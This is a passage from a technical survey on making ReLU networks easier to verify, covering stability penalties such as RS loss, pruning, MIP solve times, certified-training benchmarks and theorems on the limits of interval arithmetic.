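| + L1 | 99.00 | 82.17 | 505 | 79.13 | 21.99 |
| + small-weight pruning | 98.99 | 89.13 | 503 | 19.30 | 11.71 |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94 | 91.58 | 278 | 9.61 | 6.43 |
| + RS loss | 98.68 | 94.33 | 101 | 4.98 | 0.49 |

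The top row covers only the first 100 images, with a time limit of one hour each, and the solver still timed out on 77 of them. The averages count each timeout as the full limit, so the real search time for that network is longer than the table shows.

L1 regularisation made the largest difference and lowered standard accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. It removed two thirds of the unstable ReLUs but also made the weights sparser and smaller, so the separate effects of these changes are unclear. Small-weight pruning separates these effects better, because it left the number of unstable ReLUs almost unchanged while nearly halving the search time and cutting the build time by three quarters. Fewer terms therefore seem to help even when the number of unstable ReLUs barely changes.

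RS loss, the stability penalty in the last row, made the search 13 times faster. The total time per image fell less, from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, because most of the remaining time was spent building the problem.

### RS loss and its gradient

For a ReLU with computed bounds $l$ and $u$, the function $\mathrm{sign}(u)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(l)$ is 1 if the ReLU is stable and −1 if it is unstable. Training cannot use this function directly, because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Xiao and colleagues replace it with a smooth function of the product $ul$, which is also negative exactly when the bounds straddle zero:

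$$\mathrm{RS}(l, u) = -\tanh(1 + ul).$$

Training adds this term for every hidden neuron, multiplied by a small weight. The derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{RS}}{\partial u} = -\,l\;\mathrm{sech}^2(1 + ul), \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{RS}}{\partial l} = -\,u\;\mathrm{sech}^2(1 + ul).$$

For an unstable neuron, $l$ is negative and $u$ is positive, so a gradient step lowers $u$ and raises $l$. Each bound changes in proportion to the magnitude of the other, so the bound nearer to zero moves more, which is sensible because it needs a smaller change to make the neuron stable.

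The $\mathrm{sech}^2$ factor causes a problem because it is close to 1 when $ul$ is near −1 but decays exponentially as $ul$ becomes more negative. The table gives the penalty and its gradient with respect to $u$ for intervals centred on zero.

| Bounds | RS loss | Gradient in $u$ |
|---|---|---|
| $[-0.5, 0.5]$ | −0.64 | 0.30 |
| $[-1, 1]$ | 0 | 1.00 |
| $[-2, 2]$ | 0.995 | 0.020 |
| $[-3, 3]$ | 1.000 | 0.0000014 |

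The penalty has little effect on neurons with wide bounds, although these have the tallest triangles. Increasing the penalty's weight does not fix this, because the gradient at $[-3, 3]$ is over 200,000 times smaller than at $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Something else has to narrow the intervals first, and in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues it was probably the L1 penalty.

The method also depends on how training computes $l$ and $u$. Interval arithmetic is fast and never classifies an unstable ReLU as stable, so the penalty covers every neuron the solver would have to branch on. But the penalty also covers some neurons that never switch. Xiao and colleagues reduce this error by treating always-active ReLUs as linear and combining the weights on either side of them. Suppose an input $x$ between 0 and 1 feeds two neurons, $x + 2$ and $2 - x$, and the next layer adds their outputs. Plain interval arithmetic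 gives $[3, 5]$ for the sum, while combining the weights first cancels $x$ and gives exactly 4.

In the last hidden layer of the digit classifier trained without RS loss, an average of 70 ReLUs were unstable according to plain intervals, 43 according to improved intervals and 32 according to the verifier's own bounds. The network trained with plain intervals had 158 unstable ReLUs, compared with 101 for the one trained with improved intervals, and its search took twice as long, at 0.96 seconds. Xiao and colleagues used plain intervals for their larger networks because improved intervals need much more memory.

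### Larger perturbations and CIFAR-10

For the other settings, the "without" rows below include L1 regularisation and both kinds of pruning, and the "with" rows add RS loss.

| Dataset and ε | RS loss | Standard accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Unstable ReLUs | Search (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | without | 98.40 | 93.14 | 86.45 | 198 | 9.41 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | with | 98.10 | 93.14 | 89.79 | 108 | 1.13 |
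| MNIST, 0.3 | without | 97.75 | 91.64 | 77.99 | 161 | 11.80 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | with | 97.33 | 92.05 | 80.68 | 102 | 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | without | 64.64 | 51.58 | 45.53 | 360 | 21.75 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | with | 61.12 | 49.92 | 45.93 | 234 | 13.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | without | 50.69 | 31.28 | 7.09 | 666 | 82.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | with | 40.45 | 26.78 | 20.27 | 54 | 22.33 |

The networks trained with RS loss lost less than half a percentage point of standard accuracy on MNIST, but much more on CIFAR-10. At ε = 2/255 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy fell by 3.5 points and certified accuracy rose by 0.4 points. At ε = 8/255, standard accuracy fell by 10.2 points, but certified accuracy nearly tripled.

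The network may also have become less robust at ε = 8/255. Without RS loss, its true robust accuracy lies between 7.09% and 31.28%, because the solver ran out of time on about a quarter of the images. With RS loss, the solver settled most of them and found enough counterexamples to show that robust accuracy is at most 22.74%. Some of the gain in certified accuracy therefore comes only from faster verification. Certified training already did better in 2018. The best result Xiao and colleagues list for comparison is 35.20%, measured on 500 images at a slightly smaller ε.

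The number of unstable ReLUs also predicts search time imperfectly. The CIFAR-10 network with 54 unstable ReLUs took 22 seconds per image, while the MNIST network with 102 took under 3 seconds. Xiao and colleagues noticed that some problems with few binary variables still took a long time, but did not determine why.

In a larger digit classifier with four convolutional layers, RS loss reduced search time to 0.27 seconds per image at ε = 0.1, but building each problem still took 157 seconds. A stability penalty can almost eliminate branching without greatly reducing the time needed to compute bounds for many neurons.

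### Zeros or stability?

To test their tighter MIP formulation, Anderson and colleagues trained two digit classifiers with identical layers and 692 ReLUs each, one with an L1 penalty. They ran Gurobi on 100 verification problems per network at ε = 0.1, with a single thread and a limit of 1,800 seconds. The solve times are geometric means, with each unsolved problem counted as 1,800 seconds.

| | Without L1 | With L1 |
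|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Weights equal to zero | 0.3% | 4% |
| ReLUs known to be linear | 27.8% | 73.1% |
| Big-M encoding | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Big-M with Anderson's inequalities | 174 s | 9 s |
| Extended formulation | 890 s | 1,120 s |

Anderson and colleagues attribute the unpenalised network's slow verification largely to its dense weights. But 96% of the penalised network's weights are still nonzero, so its constraints are barely shorter. The number of ReLUs that need a binary variable fell from about 500 to about 186, so stability probably explains more of the speed-up than sparsity does. Its nonzero weights are presumably smaller too, which would flatten the remaining triangle relaxations, as the results of Plate and colleagues also suggest.

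The extended formulation, which gives each neuron its own copy of its inputs, does not fit this account neatly. It became slower even though the number of binary variables to branch on fell by the same amount. Its relaxation is already as tight as possible for each neuron, and its many extra variables may account for most of the solve time, but the experiment does not test this.

A difference in training also weakens the comparison. Anderson and colleagues trained the first network for 15 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001 and the second for 100 epochs at 0.0005. Longer training at a lower learning rate could have changed the bounds too, and one network of each kind is not enough to tell by how much.

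### Penalties that still act on wide bounds

Tsay criticises RS loss for ignoring how far a neuron is from being stable, and proposes a penalty that measures this distance. The penalty equals $\min(-l, u)$ for an unstable neuron and zero for a stable one. Its gradient with respect to the bound nearer zero has size 1 however wide the interval is, so it acts as strongly at $[-3, 3.1]$ as at $[-0.5, 0.6]$.

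Tsay adds two other penalties. One is the average width $u - l$ over all hidden neurons, which targets the big-M constants whether or not the neuron is unstable. Unlike an L1 penalty, it depends on where a weight is in the network, because a weight in an early layer can widen every later interval. The other is the relaxation gap itself. For a training input $x$, a linear program finds the lowest output that the relaxed constraints allow when the input is fixed at $x$, and the penalty is the true output minus that value. The gradient comes from the linear program's dual variables, and solving one program per training step can be enough.

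The two-neuron network and its two variants show how differently these penalties behave.

| | Original | Stable variant | Aligned variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute weights | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Average interval width | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| RS loss per neuron | 0.995 | −0.76 | 0 |
| Gradient of RS loss in $u$ | 0.020 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Tsay's stability penalty per neuron | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Relaxation gap at the centre of the ball | 2 | 0 | 1 |
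| MIP nodes | 5 | 1 | 1 |

Only the original network needs a search. Its RS loss is high but has almost no gradient, while the gradient on the aligned variant is fifty times larger. Tsay's stability penalty and the relaxation gap are both highest for the original, though they also penalise the aligned variant. Tsay acknowledges that closing the gap at one point need not close it over the whole ball. L1 and interval width cannot distinguish the original from the stable variant.

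Tsay designed these penalties for regression networks over one fixed input domain. In robustness verification, the bounds change with every image, so training would have to recompute them for each image, as training with RS loss does.

### Neuron behaviour consistency

RS loss needs interval bounds, which become very loose in deep networks and at large ε. *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't use bounds. A neuron is called consistent between an image $x$ and a nearby point $x'$ if its input has the same sign at both. The method searches the ball around $x$ for a point where many neurons change sign, then trains the network so that fewer change sign there.

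Counting sign changes gives no useful gradient, so the method compares whole layers. Write $v_i(x)$ for the vector of ReLU inputs in hidden layer $i$. The consistency score is

$$C(x, x') = \sum_i \frac{1}{\gamma_i}\,\cos\big(v_i(x), v_i(x')\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big),$$

where the cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and the last term penalises changes in the output. The factor $\gamma_i$ is 2 for the smallest layer and doubles with each larger one, so small layers count most. Each training step runs a PGD attack to find the $x'$ with the lowest score and minimises the ordinary loss minus β times that score.

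This method relates to RS loss roughly as adversarial training relates to certified training. RS loss uses interval bounds, which overestimate how many neurons can switch, whereas this method uses an attack, which finds only some of the switches. Cosine similarity also measures switching only indirectly. If a layer's values change from (10, 0.1) to (10, −0.1), the second neuron switches, but the cosine is still 0.9998.

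Liu and colleagues trained digit classifiers at ε = 0.3, then ran α,β-CROWN on 1,000 test images at three values of ε, with a limit of 120 seconds. The table gives results for their largest network, which has about 1.9 million weights. Each cell shows the percentage of images proved robust, then the percentage of stable neurons.

| Verified at | RS loss | Consistency | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 86.0 / 48.4 | 96.6 / 92.1 | 96.6 / 92.8 |
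| ε = 0.2 | 1.5 / 4.3 | 46.3 / 68.7 | 88.5 / 78.9 |
| ε = 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 52.5 | 38.9 / 53.8 |

Standard accuracy was 99.3%, 99.0% and 98.8%, respectively. RS loss alone left no stable neurons at ε = 0.3, as would be expected from its vanishing gradient in a deep network with wide bounds, although Liu and colleagues did not test that explanation. A network with a very similar layout, which Xiao and colleagues had trained at the same ε with L1 regularisation and pruning as well as RS loss, had only about 250 unstable ReLUs.

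The bottom row again shows the limits of counting stable neurons. Consistency training alone and the combined method left almost the same share of neurons stable, but the verifier could certify none of the images for the first network and 38.9% for the second. The combined training may have narrowed the bounds of the neurons that remained unstable.

Results on other datasets were more mixed. On a medium-sized network for clothing images at ε = 0.3, RS loss led to more proofs, 30.0% against 17.4%. On CIFAR-10, with training at ε = 8/255, the largest network's standard accuracy was 64.9% with consistency training, 74.1% with RS loss and 75.5% with adversarial training.

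To remove such differences in accuracy, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255 until the methods had about equal accuracy. For the smallest network at about 69% accuracy, consistency training gave 46.0% certified accuracy and RS loss gave 44.5%. At 75% accuracy, the figures were 33.0% and 1.5%. However, the network with RS loss withstood the PGD attack on only 26.4% of images, compared with 56.1% for the network with consistency training, so much of the gap in certified accuracy comes from a difference in robustness rather than in ease of verification. Liu and colleagues also used a GPU verifier, and a MIP solver might not show the same speed-ups.

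Liu and colleagues describe several related methods. Bias shaping shifts the biases of unstable neurons during training, the same change that produced the stable variant of the two-neuron network. Linearity grafting replaces unstable ReLUs with linear neurons, much like ReLU pruning. Another method sparsifies a trained network by solving a MIP, which Liu and colleagues expect to be slow for large networks.

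Stable neurons can also help other kinds of verifiers, if the verifier makes use of them. The early semidefinite certificate gained nothing from them. Boyer et al. (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, remove stably active neurons from newer semidefinite problems before solving them. On one formulation, this cut computing time by more than 60% when there were at least 1.5 stably active neurons for every unstable one. It also weakened the bound slightly, though less in networks with more stable neurons.

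### Newer evidence on pruning

*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (Lastruccio, Schulte and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of pruning on more than 1,000 networks. Most of the networks approximated a two-variable test function, and the rest modelled a chemical plant. The solver had up to two hours to find each network's best output over its whole input domain.

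They first prove from the width recursion that setting weights to zero never widens an interval bound if the other weights stay the same. Retraining after pruning could widen the intervals again, but in their experiments the intervals kept narrowing as they pruned more weights.

The study compares three methods. Weight pruning removes the smallest weights in rounds of 25%, with retraining after each round. Node pruning removes whole neurons with small incoming weights. The third method adds a penalty during training that pushes all of a neuron's incoming weights towards zero together, so that the neuron and its binary variable can be removed.

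Removing individual weights is an inefficient way to remove binary variables. Pruning 80% of the weights removed only 13% to 32% of the binary variables, because a neuron disappears only if it loses all its incoming or all its outgoing weights. Pruning 60% of the neurons removed 56% to 61% of the binary variables. The largest networks, with about 200,000 parameters, became solvable when 60% of the neurons were pruned with the group penalty, or 80% without it. Weight pruning had to remove 99% of the weights to achieve the same. This supports the interpretation of Anderson's experiment above, that zeros scattered through the weight matrices help a solver less than fewer binary variables and tighter bounds do.

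Speed-ups ranged from one to four orders of magnitude with both Gurobi and an open-source solver. Deep, narrow networks had the largest speed-ups, since tighter intervals in one layer carry over to all later layers, but they also lost the most accuracy. Lastruccio and colleagues attribute the speed-ups to smaller problems, fewer binary variables and tighter bounds. These changed together, so the study does not measure how much each contributed.

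In a preliminary test, an L2 penalty (on squared weights) before pruning worked at least as well as L1. With a penalty strength of 0.0001, weight pruning raised the median prediction error by 0.50% after L2 and by 8.39% after L1. L1's tendency to produce zeros is probably less of an advantage when pruning creates zeros anyway. As with the networks of Plate and colleagues, the ranking of methods may not hold for image classifiers.

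Pruning can also speed up the search for counterexamples without changing the network in use. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) reports that solving the verification problem on a pruned copy found adversarial inputs to the original network faster in most cases, on images of digits and clothing. This worked even when the copy's accuracy was close to random guessing, because one pass through the original network is enough to check a candidate. A proof of robustness for the pruned copy does not transfer, since the original may still have a counterexample in the ball when the copy has none.

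## What verifiable training costs in accuracy

Networks that are easy to verify tend to make more mistakes on ordinary images. RS loss lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 by ten percentage points at ε = 8/255, and certified training can lower it far more. Some of this drop may be an unavoidable effect of making a network robust. The rest could come from loose bounds, networks that are too small, or badly chosen training settings.

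### Two accuracies and a front

Certified accuracy cannot exceed standard accuracy, because a proof for the whole ball also covers the unperturbed image. A network that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label is correct and provably robust on 10% of them. At the other extreme, an adversarially trained network can classify almost 90% of the images correctly while a verifier can prove robustness for almost none of them. Every certified training method has settings that move a network between these extremes, such as α in MTL-IBP, λ in SABR and κ in interval training.

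Most papers report one setting per method, which hides the trade-off between certified and standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10 for ε = 8/255. The interval-trained network has a certified accuracy of 35.35% and a standard accuracy of 50.98%, while the one trained with SABR has 34.26% and 56.06%. Judged on certified accuracy alone, the interval-trained network is better by about one point, but it misclassifies about five more ordinary images in every hundred.

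Neither network is better on both accuracies. A setting is on the *Pareto front* if no other setting improves one accuracy without lowering the other. To compare two methods fairly, one has to compare their fronts.

### One code base for eight methods

Papers on certified training often copied results for competing methods from earlier publications, which had used different verifiers and time limits. Mao and colleagues built CTBENCH to remove these differences. They used one library to train two adversarial baselines and six certified methods on the seven-layer convolutional network that most of the field uses. They then certified the networks with MN-BaB, allowing 1,000 seconds per image.

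They also corrected an error in how earlier code handled batch normalisation. Some implementations ran the attack with one set of batch statistics and computed the ordinary loss with another, so the two parts of the loss were computed for slightly different networks. Finally, they searched over training settings for each method, including the L1 penalty, the training ε and the weight on the robust loss.

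The table gives their results in percent. The second column gives standard accuracy after ordinary training. The PGD column gives standard accuracy and accuracy under attack, and the remaining columns give standard and certified accuracy.

| Dataset and ε | Ordinary | PGD | Intervals | SABR | TAPS | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 / 98.97 | 98.87 / 98.26 | 99.08 / 98.40 | 99.16 / 98.52 | 99.18 / 98.37 |
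| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 / 93.83 | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.56 / 93.95 | 98.74 / 93.90 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 / 72.41 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 78.82 / 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 / 35.93 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 54.28 / 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 / 33.16 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 28.64 / 21.58 | 35.97 / 27.73 |

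Compared with ordinary training, MTL-IBP lowers standard accuracy by 0.3 points on MNIST at ε = 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the drop is 12 points at ε = 2/255 and 37 points at ε = 8/255.

Retuning raised certified accuracy in most settings, and the older methods gained most. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the certified accuracy of interval training rose from the published 52.85% to 55.99%, while that of MTL-IBP rose from 63.24% to 64.41%. In the published results for MNIST at ε = 0.3, interval training left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best method, but only 2.48% more after retuning.

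Most of that last improvement came from tuning. The published certified accuracy of interval training on MNIST at ε = 0.3 was 93.10%. The CTBENCH code reached 93.18% with the same settings and 93.80% with tuned ones. Mao and colleagues warn that the effects of the tuning and the code changes cannot be fully separated, because the batch normalisation fix made some of the new settings possible.

Some of the gains in certified accuracy came only from giving up standard accuracy, because the methods were tuned for certified accuracy, with standard accuracy treated as a bonus. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP's certified accuracy was 3.1 points higher than its published result, but its standard accuracy was 3.9 points lower.

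### Tuning for both accuracies at once

Kaulen and colleagues (ICML 2026) searched for whole fronts. For each method and benchmark, they trained 300 networks in three runs of 100. After each network, a Bayesian optimiser updated its estimate of how the settings affect both accuracies, then chose the settings predicted to extend the front most. Verifying every network exactly would have taken too long, so the search used intervals, CROWN-IBP and CROWN. They ran α,β-CROWN only on networks on or near the resulting front, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

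The table shows the network that Kaulen and colleagues picked from each front to compare with CTBENCH. Each cell gives standard and certified accuracy in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 56.06 / 34.26 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
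| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Even some of the CTBENCH networks were badly tuned. Retuning raised SABR's standard accuracy by 11.5 points and its certified accuracy by 6.5 points on TinyImageNet. For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, the gains were 8.7 and 3.8 points.

These gains reduce some of the apparent progress of newer methods. In the original publications, MTL-IBP beat CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 by 8.6 points in standard accuracy and 9.3 points in certified accuracy. With both methods retuned, it leads by about 3.5 points on each. At ε = 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, with interval training and CROWN-IBP supplying the part with higher standard accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has stalled. They do not extend this conclusion to small radii, where SABR and MTL-IBP make up the whole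 front and performed better than their original publications reported.

The newer AD-CERT beat MTL-IBP by half a point in certified accuracy on TinyImageNet, but that comparison used the CTBENCH figure for MTL-IBP. The retuned MTL-IBP network has almost the same standard accuracy as AD-CERT's network, and its certified accuracy is 2.5 points higher.

Earlier papers had fixed or abandoned several of the better settings. Interval training and CROWN-IBP did better when the ordinary loss kept more weight for longer. Keeping the linear bounds until the end of training also helped on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, as in the original CROWN-IBP experiments.

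The search that produced these fronts may have missed networks whose proofs need branching, because it relied on faster verifiers that did not always rank networks as α,β-CROWN did. The rankings matched almost exactly on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, but for MTL-IBP at ε = 2/255 the rank correlation was only 0.33, over ten networks. Repeated training runs also varied by up to half a point, so Kaulen and colleagues count only larger differences as real.

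Like most of the field, they also chose settings using the test images. When they held out part of the training set for this instead, the fronts were worse throughout at ε = 2/255 and almost throughout at ε = 8/255. Published accuracies are therefore somewhat too high, though part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on.

### Universal approximation with interval proofs

Better tuning leaves a gap, which raises the question of whether interval bounds must cost accuracy. An existence theorem suggests that they need not. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set and any tolerance $\delta > 0$. They prove that some finite ReLU network $n$ satisfies

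$$[\min_B f + \delta,\; \max_B f - \delta] \;\subseteq\; n^\sharp(B) \;\subseteq\; [\min_B f - \delta,\; \max_B f + \delta]$$

for every box $B$ in that set, where $n^\sharp(B)$ is the output interval that interval arithmetic computes. The classical approximation theorem guarantees only that the network's values are close to those of $f$. Here its interval bounds are close to the true range as well, on all boxes at once.

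The proof cuts $f$ into horizontal slices of height $\delta/2$. For each slice it builds a network that outputs 1 wherever $f$ lies well above the slice and 0 wherever $f$ lies well below it. Each network adds up small bumps, one for each of a set of grid boxes, and caps the sum $t$ at 1 by computing $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - t)$. The cap keeps interval errors from accumulating. Each slice contributes an error of at most $\delta/2$, and at most two slices can be wrong at each end of the output interval, so each end is off by at most $\delta$.

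The same trick repairs the two-neuron network, whose ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2 on the ball. One extra neuron can therefore clip the sum at 2 without changing the margin anywhere in the ball:

$$m = 0.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big).$$

The outer ReLU is never negative, so interval arithmetic now gives a lower bound of 0.5, which is the true minimum. A MIP solver would not need to branch either. But this ReLU fixes the bound only for this ball. If ε falls to 0.5, the true minimum rises to 1.5, while the interval bound stays at 0.5. A network whose interval bounds are accurate on every ball needs many such ReLUs.

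Baader and colleagues conclude that for any accurate network, there is an equally accurate one that interval bounds can certify as well as an exact verifier can certify the original. If training does not find such a network, either the network being trained was too small or the optimiser failed.

The theorem sets no useful limit on the size of the network, because the construction may use a bump for every box on a grid. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a grid with points only at 0 and 1 has $3^{784}$ boxes, roughly $10^{374}$. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to a broad class of activation functions called "squashable".

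### Three points that intervals cannot separate

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a result that seems to contradict this. Its data set has three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with labels −1, +1 and −1, and the sign of the network's output is the predicted label. Balls around neighbouring points touch when the radius reaches 1, so a perfect classifier would be robust at every radius below 1. The paper proves that no ReLU network of any size or architecture lets interval arithmetic certify all three points at every such radius.

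The argument is short:

1. The output must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it is exactly 0 at both −1 and 1.
2. They prove that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two different points, there is an interval strictly between those points whose computed bounds include that output.
3. So some interval strictly inside $(-1, 1)$ has computed bounds that include 0, and interval arithmetic cannot certify the ball of radius below 1 that contains it.

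The two theorems are compatible because the impossibility theorem depends on letting the radius approach 1. For a fixed radius of 0.99, some function stays at least 0.01 away from zero on all three balls. The approximation theorem with δ = 0.005 then gives a network that interval analysis can certify.

A stricter limit applies to networks with one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels, and require outputs of exactly +1 or −1 at each point. For any radius α up to 1, interval analysis cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ or more such points, which is nine points for α = 0.5. One hidden layer is still enough to classify any such set robustly when no interval proof is required.

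Mirman and colleagues think their results explain the accuracy gap in certified training. That claim seems too strong for the usual benchmarks, which fix one ε and use deep networks. The three-point theorem would matter there only if images of different classes lay barely more than 2ε apart. Mirman and colleagues also cite a proof that converting an arbitrary network into one that can be analysed with intervals is NP-hard. This may be more relevant, since it concerns finding a suitable network rather than whether one exists.

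### Exact bounds for whole classes of functions

A tighter relaxation makes exact analysis possible for more functions. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) ask which piecewise linear functions can be represented by a ReLU network for which a relaxation gives exact output bounds on every input box. The table shows the answers for functions of one variable.

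| Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | Any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no |
| CROWN with a fixed lower slope | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes |

Interval bounds can be exact for a rising function because it is a sum of rising steps. Clipping makes the bounds on each step exact, and all the steps are lowest at one end of the box and highest at the other, so the sum of their bounds is also exact. Interval bounds fail on $|x|$ for the same reason they fail on the three points. The function equals 1 at both −1 and 1, so the computed bounds for some smaller interval between them include 1, although $|x|$ stays below 1 there.

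Even the triangle relaxation fails on some functions of two or more variables, such as the maximum of two numbers. This is surprising because the maximum is monotone, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range.

Multi-neuron relaxations do better but can still give loose bounds, as Mao and colleagues show with a small example. The hidden neurons of their network can output $(u_1, u_2) = (2, 0)$ or $(0, 2)$ but never $(1, 1)$. A convex relaxation that treats each layer separately must also allow $(1, 1)$, which lies halfway between them. The later layers compute $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is at least 1 on every output that can occur but 0 at $(1, 1)$. The computed lower bound is therefore at most 0, even if the relaxation treats all neurons in a layer jointly. Treating several layers jointly does not remove the problem in general, but splitting the input region into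 convex pieces does.

Based on the one-variable results, Baader and colleagues suspect that tighter relaxations leave more networks to choose from, so training should find better ones if the optimisation problems can be solved. The small gain from smoothed CROWN training also suggests this.

### Where the accuracy goes

Adversarial training shows roughly how much accuracy a network loses by becoming robust when that robustness doesn't have to be provable. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it lowers standard accuracy from 91.27% to 88.67%, and on TinyImageNet from 47.96% to 46.78%. Certified training lowers accuracy several times as much on both datasets.

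The comparison is clearest at ε = 8/255, where the PGD-trained network in CTBENCH withstands attacks on 35.93% of test images and the MTL-IBP network on 36.02%. Their standard accuracies are 78.71% and 54.28%. If both are about equally robust, making that robustness provable lowered standard accuracy by about 24 points. However, the attack may overstate the PGD-trained network's robustness, while proofs confirm nearly all of the MTL-IBP figure.

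At small ε, the interval bound used in training appears to be a major source of lost accuracy. CTBENCH compares certified accuracy with the propagation tightness of the interval bounds. On MNIST at ε = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, methods that produced looser bounds always had higher certified accuracy. The best networks had a tightness close to zero and were certified with a stronger verifier.

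This pattern does not appear at ε = 0.3 and 8/255. Training less strongly for verifiability at these radii can leave the verifier unable to prove robustness, so the loss of accuracy is harder to avoid with current methods.

The evidence for limited capacity is weaker. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a five-layer interval-trained network left 771 test images uncertified and a seven-layer one left 620. A larger network therefore helps, but 526 images were uncertified for both. Kaulen and colleagues found that a wider version of the seven-layer network did very well on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, although narrower and shallower networks also appeared on the combined fronts. Their 300-second verification limit may have favoured the smaller networks. Both tests used networks far smaller than those in the approximation theorem.

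Different methods also fail on many of the same images. At ε = 8/255, 5,206 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images were not certified for any of the six methods. If the methods failed independently, the expected number would be 766. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically hard, but all six methods train with interval bounds, so a weakness in those bounds could also explain the overlap.

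Poor tuning mattered most on TinyImageNet. SABR's standard accuracy in CTBENCH was 16 points below that of adversarial training, and the search by Kaulen and colleagues closed more than two thirds of this gap while also raising certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the same search raised SABR's standard accuracy by three points but lowered its certified accuracy by one. Tuning therefore explains little of the accuracy loss at that radius, where the loss is largest.

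### The largest certified networks

The standard seven-layer network has more than 10 million parameters, according to Mao and colleagues, and it was still the field's main test network in 2026. The most demanding data set with published results for the ε-ball is the 1,000-class ImageNet64, where CC-IBP reached 11.87% certified accuracy at ε = 1/255, which allows each pixel to change by at most one brightness level. TinyImageNet, which has fewer classes, is the largest data set on which anyone has compared the methods systematically. The best certified accuracy in that comparison is about 31% at the same ε.

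The amount of computation required is one reason for these limits. The search over settings for MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet alone took Kaulen and colleagues 1,577 hours on modern graphics processors, before any exact verification.

Accepting a weaker guarantee does not increase the share of images certified for this kind of perturbation. Randomised smoothing adds noise to the input and certifies robustness with high probability instead of certainty. Mao and colleagues compared their results with a recent version of it, which certified at most 51.98% of CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255 and 14.57% at ε = 8/255, while their MTL-IBP results were 64.41% and 35.41%.

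Work on sequence models is at an earlier stage. Xie and Alanwar obtained interval certificates that hold however many times a perturbed passage of context is repeated, but only for small models. On one task, simple recurrent models trained for such certificates kept standard accuracy above 80% in every run, while Mamba, a more complex design, fell below 78% in two of three runs.

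## Measured comparisons of exact verification cost across training methods

Certified training gives up accuracy to make proofs faster, but few experiments measure how much faster they become. Most papers report only the share of images that a verifier settles within a time limit, so a one-second proof counts the same as a fifteen-minute one. The clearest comparison of solver times is still by Tjeng and colleagues, from 2017 and revised in 2019.

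### One digit classifier, trained in two ways

One comparison timed exact verification with Gurobi at ε = 0.1 on two digit classifiers with 4,804 ReLUs each, one trained with Wong and Kolter's method and the other with adversarial training.

| | Wong and Kolter's method | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | 98.11% | 99.04% |
| True robust accuracy | 95.62% | 92.79% to 95.79% |
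| Unstable ReLUs | 121 | 546 |
| ReLUs that are always inactive | 3,130 | 875 |
| Mean nodes | 1.91 | 750 |
| Nodes at the 95th percentile | 0 | 3,529 |
| Most nodes for one image | 1,387 | 50,360 |
| Mean time | 3.52 s | 135.74 s |

Verifying the certified network took 39 times less time and almost 400 times fewer nodes. But the solver didn't branch on either network for the median image. The difference comes from a minority of hard images, including the 3% on which the solver timed out for the adversarially trained network. If each timeout counts as the full limit of 1,200 seconds, those images contribute 36 seconds of that network's 135.74-second mean, and a longer limit would have widened the gap.

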